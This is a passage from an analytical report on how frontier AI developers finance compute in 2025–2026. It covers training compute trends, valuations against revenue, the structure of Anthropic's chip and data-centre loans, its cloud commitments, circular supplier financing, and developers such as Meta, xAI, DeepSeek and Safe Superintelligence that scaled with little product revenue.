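A developer might also move machines on purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI by shifting compute from research to customers, with outside auditors checking the split. In their hypothetical example, research that improves capabilities falls from about two-thirds of a company's compute to 20%, and customers receive 51%. The proposal depends on the machines being largely interchangeable. A company could also shift compute from customers to research, as people worried about a compute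 overhang fear, much faster than it could build a data centre.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each numbered version of GPT used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which it released earlier the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

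Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge quantities of text, then post-train it to solve problems and follow instructions, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Pre-training used to take about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched using the new methods with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI treats the tenfold saving in pre-training as a rough estimate because it varies between tests and comes from limited data.

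The new post-training methods let OpenAI build a better model for less, but OpenAI could also have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and perhaps got a better one still. Epoch AI argues that post-training a larger model would have required more experiments, more specially prepared data and more time. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, which threatened OpenAI's revenue, and people had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time it had.

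This account of OpenAI's reasons is plausible, but outsiders inferred it. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it.

Competition for customers seems to have made GPT-5's final training run smaller and its release earlier. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was still projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, slightly above Epoch AI's later estimate of $8.3 billion. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

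Epoch AI expected the pause to be short because post-training compute had been growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. Further gains would then again require much larger training runs.

### Better methods and smaller runs

At Anthropic, small training runs were still common more than a year later. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the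 disclosure.

By the formula above, 10^26 operations cost about $225 million, which is at most about a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's final training runs together cost more than this, because it released several models that year and reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Applying the same formula to the middle of Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5 gives about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore probably took less computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had trained two years earlier.

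The word "most" allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. What counts as part of a run is also debatable. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model's official total can omit most of the compute that made it good.

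Algorithmic progress means needing less training compute to reach the same level of capability. Epoch AI calls the term something of a misnomer, because it includes better data as well as better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, faster than earlier studies had found but broadly in line with them. At that rate, a developer could match this year's model next year with a sixth of the compute. A training run of 10^26 operations in 2026 would achieve as much as one of 3.6 × 10^27 operations using 2024 methods.

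Developers need compute to test ideas for these improvements. Kaplan still describes it as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, when Meta had needed 30.8 million, on faster chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, as Epoch AI notes, so a developer with few chips would have gained less from them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in compute slows progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic improvement. This link is an assumption, and past data can hardly separate the effects of compute from those of better algorithms, because compute and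 capability have grown together so steadily since 2019.

### If revenue mostly buys experiments

In 2024, OpenAI had $1.9 billion in revenue left after paying for inference. That was enough to pay for its final training runs four times over, but only 38% of what it spent on R&D compute. Investors paid for most of the research that year, so counting only final runs could make OpenAI's scaling look self-supporting when it wasn't.

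The size of the largest training run also becomes a poor measure of what revenue has achieved. A developer can double its research budget, find better methods and release a stronger model that took less compute to train than the last one. Anyone who judges progress by training compute would see a slowdown. The commenters on Kaplan's disclosure worry about this because many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large amounts of compute.

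Labs can fund experiments a little at a time, whereas a giant training run needs a huge cluster all at once. One more month of good sales can pay for another few thousand experiments, some of them run at night on machines that serve customers by day. Steady revenue would then tend to produce steady improvement, which favours Christiano's picture of gradual progress. The machines that serve customers are also more useful in a sudden research push if researchers can run experiments on them without first gathering them into one enormous cluster.

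Experimental findings are harder to keep from rivals than a trained model. Denain and Wu observe that if most of the cost is in finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of that cost. Companies behind the frontier should then need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. If the effect is real, a leader's customers are also paying for part of its competitors' research.

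## What investors and lenders financed, and on what security

Outside capital paid for most of OpenAI's research in 2024 and most of Anthropic's until 2026. If sales attracted that money, investors should have paid more for these companies as revenue grew, and lenders should have looked for commitments from customers to keep buying. But a small chance of enormous success can also justify the price to shareholders, because their gains have no upper limit. Lenders earn the same interest whether a developer's revenue doubles or rises tenfold, so they mainly want to know that the payments will arrive.

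### Money that came before sales

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, almost eleven months before OpenAI opened its API. OpenAI had no commercial product then, so product revenue cannot have been the reason for the investment. Microsoft gained a large customer for its cloud business and access to technology that it later used in its own products.

On January 23, 2023, less than eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion over several years. Newspapers had reported talks about a new investment in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so its success did not prompt the talks. The deal reportedly valued OpenAI at $29 billion, roughly a thousand times its reported 2022 revenue of about $28 million. ChatGPT's popularity may have increased the sum, but the product was still free when Microsoft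 made its announcement, so there was not yet evidence that its users would pay.

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023, when Anthropic's annual revenue was $41 million. Like Microsoft, Amazon sold the kind of computing that its investment would help buy, so it had a reason to invest that ordinary shareholders lacked.

Frontier scaling could therefore begin without much revenue. But Microsoft's $11 billion and the $8 billion that Amazon had invested by 2025 total less than a quarter of what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November 2026.

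### How valuations moved with revenue

The table compares later funding rounds with the revenue each company was earning at the time. The multiple is the company's valuation divided by that revenue.

| Round | Raised ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) | Annual revenue ($ billion) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | 3.7 | 42 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | ≈ 1.5 | ≈ 40 |
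| Anthropic, September 2025 | 13 | 183 | over 5 | under 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 852 | over 25 | under 34 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 47 | 20.5 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 81 | 1,500 | ≈ 68 | ≈ 22 |

Rows marked ≈ use four times one quarter's revenue. OpenAI's 2024 row uses full-year revenue, and the remaining rows use run rates. The figures for OpenAI's 2026 round come from youraireference.pages.dev (2026), a little-known reference site. The figures for Anthropic's share offering come from *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

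Between March 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about 45-fold and its valuation about 24-fold. This is consistent with sales attracting capital. The ratio of valuation to revenue fell by almost half, which suggests that early investors had already paid for some of the growth. The $61.5 billion valuation they accepted in March 2025 is less than Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In that sense, investors supplied the money before the revenue came, though they may have done so because they expected it.

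Revenue only partly explains the valuations. OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was probably a higher multiple of revenue than Anthropic's a month earlier, although OpenAI was losing far more money. Accounting explains part of the difference, because OpenAI excludes the cloud platforms' share of sales from its revenue and Anthropic includes it. Investors may also have valued the hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users who did not yet pay.

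A disappointing quarter is a better test because it can separate the effect of revenue from that of long-term hopes. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered its expected value by only about 4% on the news. He adds that traders already knew its models had been having problems, so the full effect may have been larger. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that in early September, traders on the prediction market Polymarket saw about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion after its first day of trading. The company sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which was above the range it had proposed, and increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. Investors were nervous about technology shares in general that month, so the slower growth explains at most part of the shortfall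 from $2 trillion.

Anthropic raised the most money after it had stopped needing outside funding for daily operations. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. It raised more than $110 billion in the following six months, when its operations were producing cash. Investors were paying for capacity that Anthropic would use years later, and high sales made them more willing to do so.

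### Lending against a promise to pay rent

Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion, that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion that other companies borrowed for the project, most of it for chips and the rest for buildings.

The chip loan works like this:

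1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than a gigawatt of computing systems for five years. They use TPUs, AI chips that Google developed with the chip company Broadcom.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, who include Blackstone and several global banks.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic.
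4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the racks serve as collateral, and Broadcom covers most of the lenders' remaining losses.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

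The debt has three layers, or tranches. Broadcom's promise to cover losses, called a backstop, applies only to the first two.

| Tranche | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the full $34.5 billion was outstanding. Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Its liability reportedly stops at $29 billion. Ignoring unpaid interest and selling costs, the losses after a sale would fall as follows:

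| Racks sell for ($ billion) | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

The A1 and A2 lenders, who supply 87% of the money, would take a loss only if the racks were nearly worthless or Broadcom could not pay, so they had little need to assess Anthropic's sales. The B lenders had to believe that Anthropic would keep paying or that the racks would hold their value.

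### What 5.75% and 8.5% show

The 8.5% rate puts a rough limit on how likely the B lenders thought a default was. Suppose safe government bonds pay 4%, a figure chosen for illustration. If *p* is the chance of default in a year and *L* is the share of the debt that lenders would then lose, a B loan does as well as the safe bond on average when

1.085 × (1 − *p* × *L*) = 1.04.

If a default would wipe out the loan, *p*, the chance of default, is about 4% a year, or 19% over five years. If lenders would lose half, *p* is about 8% a year. The lenders' own estimate was probably lower, because they also want compensation for bearing risk and for holding debt that is hard to sell. The B lenders evidently thought that Anthropic would probably repay them, but that it was less safe than a long-established company.

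The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the A2 and B rates would come to $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. The gap reflects both Broadcom's backstop and A2's right to be repaid first, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on what the backstop was worth to investors.

That limit assumes that enough lenders would have accepted 8.5%. Lenders were willing to provide $4.5 billion through the B tranche without Broadcom's support, but AI XPV Platform would have needed nearly eight times as much to borrow the whole $34.5 billion that way. For that much, lenders might have demanded a much higher rate or refused. Broadcom's support may have done more to increase the size of the loan than to lower its cost.

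The rates are also weak evidence of how much lenders expected Anthropic's revenue to grow, because they needed only enough revenue to cover the rent. If the rent repays the whole debt in equal yearly amounts at an average rate of 6%, it comes to about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annual revenue when it announced the project, but only about 12% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Without that growth, Anthropic would have struggled to pay the rent, and Broadcom would probably have had to step in.

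Epoch AI considers the project a good test of whether investors will lend against future revenue, because much of the financing was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But Epoch AI does not date every loan. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in both the first and second quarters of that year, so a lender who signed in May was dealing with a far larger business than one who signed in January.

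### Borrowing to build the data centres

Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished buildings and leases the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

For one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest. Fluidstack's first lease there runs for ten years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

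Lake Mariner's rate is two points higher than the A2 chip debt's, although Google is at least as strong a company as Broadcom. Construction risk could explain the difference. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Parekh illustrates this risk with Cipher, another of the five developers, which will itself pay up to $359 million if one of its Texas projects goes over budget.

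Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first in a programme meant to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028 for developers including OpenAI. At the same cost per gigawatt, the programme would require about $690 billion, and Broadcom would have to back roughly $600 billion of that if its share stayed the same. Epoch AI expects lending to become easier as payments arrive and lenders gain experience. However, Ortutay reports that borrowing had become more expensive by November, partly because the sector needed so much cash.

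Anthropic had only $6.2 billion of debt at that point. Other companies owe the loans for its chips and buildings, and Anthropic's role in those loans is a promise to pay rent.

### What a compute commitment binds a developer to

Such promises are part of Anthropic's compute commitments, along with its contracts with cloud companies. Many of the cloud contracts set a minimum spend. If Northfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, promised to buy $10 billion of cloud computing but used only $7 billion, it would still owe the other $3 billion. Lawyers call this payment a true-up.

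*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's minimum spending commitments as $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Spread evenly over each contract, these total about $34 billion a year. The Google and Amazon contracts include true-ups. Anthropic may cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, and it generally pays all three companies only as they deliver working machines.

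Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Forlini, in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and Mowshowitz took different totals from the same filing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) has the most complete breakdown, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) has the latest total.

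| Total ($ billion) | Document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | Draft seen by Reuters, reported in late September (Dina) | At least this much with six partners over a decade |
| Up to 750 | Draft seen by the Wall Street Journal, reported in October (Parekh) | About 450 of cloud contracts, over 160 of chip leases and up to 150 still under negotiation |
| 542–567 | Public prospectus, October 26 (Forlini) | 417 of agreements, plus 125–150 of further capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
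| ≈ 800 | The same prospectus (Mowshowitz) | A rounded total |
| 895.4 | Amendment of November 2 (Radar Digital) | Signed purchase commitments and leases |
| 900.9 | Amendment of November 10 (EconoTimes) | The same, updated |

Some of the increase is real. Between the September draft and the November 2 amendment, the minimum for Google rose by $10 billion and the minimum for Microsoft by $13.5 billion. Anthropic's maximum possible spending on capacity from Elon Musk's companies also rose, from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion by late October. These increases total about $60 billion, less than a sixth of the difference between $518 billion and $895.4 billion. The rest comes from other contracts and from differences in what each count includes. Forlini, for example, separately lists $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners run data centres that Anthropic equips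 for itself.

Even in the November 2 amendment, the total depends on which agreements are counted. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is under agreements that someone could still end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or obtaining permits. Excluding these leaves about $682 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion under agreements with no fixed price, which would bring the $895.4 billion to more than $1 trillion. The $682 billion figure is better for judging what Anthropic would owe if demand fell, and the $1 trillion figure is better for judging how much compute it plans to use.

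The payments extend over almost twenty years. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments from October 2027 through 2030 therefore average about $117 billion a year. To keep revenue at 1.72 times its compute bill, as in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year in that period, three times its third-quarter pace.

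Customer contracts cover very little of Anthropic's commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, a little over 1% of its commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that paid by usage, and two customers supplied about a fifth of total revenue. Anthropic has begun offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

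Suppliers relied on sales continuing to grow, on Anthropic's large cash reserves and, in some deals, on another company's guarantee. They therefore did not insist on signed customer contracts, though they might have if existing sales had been their main security.

Expected revenue also determines how much capacity Anthropic commits to buy. The company has to order capacity years ahead, and Amodei said in December 2025 that it planned around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it thought possible. If Anthropic still plans this way, a rise in sales would both add cash and raise the forecast, allowing the company to sign larger contracts.

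### When building costs more than operations bring in

Hyperscalers have to build data centres before developers pay to use them. For years they could fund this mostly from the profits of older businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping. But in June 2026, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, was on course to overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Capital spending is the cash that companies pay for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.

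A company with $100 billion of operating cash flow and $110 billion of capital spending must cover the remaining $10 billion from savings, borrowing or share sales. It can still be very profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of new equipment over several years. But if it borrows or sells shares, its building programme depends partly on outside investors.

Two reports from late October 2026 are relevant to the forecast but do not settle it. Radar Digital reported that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in a record share offering to finance AI, as one would expect of a company whose plans exceed its cash flow. But Sean reports that Microsoft's capital spending fell short of $50 billion, as some of the computing capacity it rents arrived late. Such a delay could postpone the crossing by a quarter without changing the trend.

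Capital spending also leaves out some of what the hyperscalers have agreed to pay. Amazon had $165 billion of leases that had not yet started, which it will owe even if it builds nothing more itself. To pay for these leases and its own data centres, Amazon relies partly on developers' commitments. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion is about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract in September.

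### Suppliers that pay their own customers

Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon. Critics call such arrangements circular financing. They worry that suppliers are creating some of the demand for their own products, and that the resulting sales make both supplier and customer look financially stronger than they are.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in Northfield, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of a promising company. If Northfield then earns plenty from its customers, both companies do well. If Northfield fails, the chip maker has given away chips that cost it $3 billion to make, and its own money paid for the sales that encouraged its investors.

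Amazon's investment in Anthropic could fund part of Anthropic's spending with Amazon. In April 2026, Amazon committed another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets milestones, on top of its earlier $8 billion, according to inter.capital. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and the prospectus gives a minimum of $110 billion. If Anthropic spent all $33 billion of Amazon's money with Amazon, it would cover 30% of that minimum. Without the conditional $20 billion, it would cover 12%. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

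Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to capefearadvisors. Forlini puts potential financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon in 2026 at a total of $77 billion. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's total commitments but more than it owes in the next year, so suppliers could finance much of the early expansion.

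Defenders of these arrangements can point out that suppliers have long helped customers pay for expensive equipment. A supplier often understands the equipment better than a bank does and can find another use for it if the buyer fails. The better defence is that AI companies also receive money from their own customers. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it more than its compute bill, so it could have met that bill without any supplier's investment.

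That defence is weaker if some of the customers are also suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic and buy its products. Most sales through their cloud marketplaces are ultimately to other businesses, so it would be wrong to count all of them as circular. But neither Reuters nor Parekh names Anthropic's two largest customers, and the circular share of revenue would be larger if either were a supplier.

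The guarantees carry a different risk: several losses could occur together. If Anthropic stopped paying because demand for AI had collapsed, other developers would not want its used chips, and Broadcom would have to pay lenders just as its own sales were falling. This happened to telecommunications equipment makers around 2001, when customers they had lent heavily to went bankrupt and left a glut of equipment. Broadcom's backstop protects lenders well if only Anthropic gets into trouble, but less well if the whole industry does.

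Circular financing is a greater concern at OpenAI, because revenue from customers covered less than half of its adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $80 billion of planned investment from Amazon and Nvidia, which both supply it with computing. Part of Amazon's money was conditional. Their pledges made up about two-thirds of the $122 billion round that closed in March. The other $42 billion is better evidence of what OpenAI's sales and prospects could attract by themselves, because most of it came from investors with no product to sell to the company.

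## Developers that scaled with little product revenue

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence each built up their research mostly with money from sources other than AI sales. This makes them better cases for judging whether a developer needs such sales to stay at the frontier. The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic can't answer that question, because both companies already had large AI sales when they raised their largest sums.

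Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. The company replaced several of the tests in late October 2026, so later scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models in November, with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Meta's highest-scoring model that month, Muse Wonder, scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta*).

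| Developer | Main source of research money | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors, then customers | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2, November) |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | 57 (GPT-6 Astra, October) |
| Google DeepMind | Google's search and advertising profits | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon, October) |
| Meta | Advertising profits | 44 (Muse Wonder, November) |
| xAI | Its founder, investors and SpaceX | 50 or lower (October) |
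| DeepSeek | A hedge fund | 46 or lower (October) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | No score |

In the October ranking, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came sixth, so xAI and DeepSeek ranked no higher than seventh. No model with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek's, scored above 46.

### Profits from search and advertising

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and supported it through years of losses. According to DeepMind's British accounts for 2019, Google's parent group wrote off about £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debts. Google now sells its Gemini models by subscription and through its cloud business, but its other profits were large enough to pay for DeepMind's research long before that revenue existed.

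Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's share. It is unclear whether that was more than OpenAI had. If the two had about the same amount, a shortage of compute would not explain why Gemini 4 Argon trailed the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models by 5 to 8 points in October.

Meta is a clearer example because it gave its Llama models away for years and sold no access to its models until July 2026. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the Meta Model API, launched with the closed model Muse Spark 1.1, as the company's first paid access. By then Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and planned capital spending of $115–135 billion for 2026, according to a summary of a Next Web article on daily.dev. It owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips at the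 end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, though in mid-2025 it used roughly half of its compute to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also offered leading researchers enormous pay packages.

This seemed to work for a while. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that Meta's first Muse Spark model scored 43 in April 2026 and its third scored 54 in August. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on a slightly revised index, behind only two Anthropic models, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced that Meta had reached the frontier. The same model scores 37 on the new tests, and Muse Wonder scores 44, which is 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

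Some of the change came from Anthropic and OpenAI releasing stronger models in the meantime. The tests also became harder and less public. About 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to prepare for, so a model that did well mainly on familiar tests would lose ground. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task to test, compared with $6.95 for Muse Wonder, so part of Fable's lead may come from using more computation on each answer.

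Funded by advertising and with almost no AI sales, Meta went from well behind the leading developers to near the front on one set of tests in about five months. It has not kept level with them on a newer set. Even companies this rich are running short of spare cash. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds that the combined free cash flow of five American hyperscalers, including Meta and Google's parent company, fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

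### xAI and the data centre it rented out

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Investors put in $12 billion over two rounds in 2024 and another $20 billion in January 2026. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI the following month, in what CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion* describes as an all-stock deal. According to Epoch AI, xAI's run-rate revenue was below $1 billion in late 2025. At the end of that year, it had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100 chips, most of them in two Memphis data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

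In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which was growing faster than it had planned, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at a rate that would have multiplied them by 80 in a year. The deal gave Anthropic access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. xAI moved its work to Colossus 2, which it plans to expand to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100 chips. Anthropic is also renting part of that site.

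SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that the agreement to rent compute to Anthropic runs until May 2029 and is worth more than $40 billion. *Anthropic to Pay xAI $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute Capacity*, a SOURCE // NEWS repost of a news report, puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month and says either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If that is right, SpaceX can count on only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, at any one time. The report also quotes the prospectus as saying that the deal lets SpaceX "monetize unused compute capacity".

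Colossus 1 held more than half of the computing power in the two Memphis centres at the end of 2025. xAI had been able to buy those chips without relying on revenue from customers, but Anthropic's customers made them worth more to Anthropic than to xAI. Anthropic's rent of $15 billion a year is at least 15 times what xAI was earning from its own products a few months earlier. If the rent covered only Colossus 1, it would come to up to $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, about twice the top of the range Denain and Wu used for training costs. The true price is lower because the rent also covers some of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

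xAI remained competitive after the rental, at least at first. Its Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July, when Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50, up from two in early June. In September, Grok 4.6 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the older tests. From May onwards, however, xAI was no longer a clear example of scaling without AI revenue. If SpaceX spends the rent on Colossus 2, money from Anthropic's customers will fund part of a competitor's expansion.

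### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and initially funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he also ran, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). High-Flyer already owned a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips, which it had built for roughly 1 billion yuan ($150 million) before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China.

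The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model cost roughly $6 million. Much of DeepSeek's fame comes from the claim, repeated by Fortune (2026), that it trained a leading model for that amount. The figure leaves out all other costs, so the hedge fund contributed much more, though still little compared with the billions that American developers were spending.

DeepSeek puts more than 70% of its compute into training, according to 张's summary of Epoch AI's research, and its API has an estimated gross margin of 70–80%. But anyone may download its models and sell access to them, so DeepSeek receives only about $8 of every $100 that customers spend on them. Its sales therefore greatly understate its effect on the market. Epoch AI estimates those sales at about $1 billion a year, and China Money Network at $500 million.

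DeepSeek may now need more money than its hedge fund backer can provide. It is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market and is about to appoint its first chief financial officer. Its reported valuation of $74 billion is 74 to 148 times its annual revenue, depending on which revenue estimate is right, compared with about 21 times for Anthropic. DeepSeek's current sales could not justify that price, so buyers would be paying for its research record and prospects.

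### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company said it would build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it had done so. Investors gave it $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

Investors could not have based that valuation on sales, so some will fund frontier research because of the people doing it. But $3 billion would have paid for only about four months of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, or roughly three months of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, with nothing left for salaries.

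In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that larger companies spend much of their compute on serving users and much of their researchers' time on product features, so their advantage in research resources is smaller than their advantage in total resources. The argument was reasonable in 2025, when inference took about half of OpenAI's compute spending. It applies less well to Anthropic, which kept more than two-thirds of a far larger budget for research in early 2026.

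Safe Superintelligence had released no model for outsiders to test at the time of that interview, so its example shows what investors will fund but not whether a developer can reach the frontier this way. Sutskever also said he might release something before superintelligence after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

### How six Chinese developers earn money

Epoch AI published a study in October 2026 of six Chinese developers, whose AI revenue together comes to about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

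| Developer | AI revenue, annual rate in September 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | ≈ 4 |
| Alibaba | ≈ 2.4 |
| Z.ai | ≈ 1.8 |
| Moonshot AI | ≈ 1 |
| DeepSeek | ≈ 1 |
| MiniMax | ≈ 0.8 |
| **All six** | **≈ 11** |
| OpenAI | ≈ 40 |
| Anthropic | ≈ 65 |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they omit much of the companies' other AI revenue. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion from AI-related products in the second quarter, an annual rate of $7.3 billion. Counting all of that would raise the total for the six developers to about 15% of the two American developers' revenue, though a fair comparison would then also have to add Google's and Microsoft's AI revenue to the American total.

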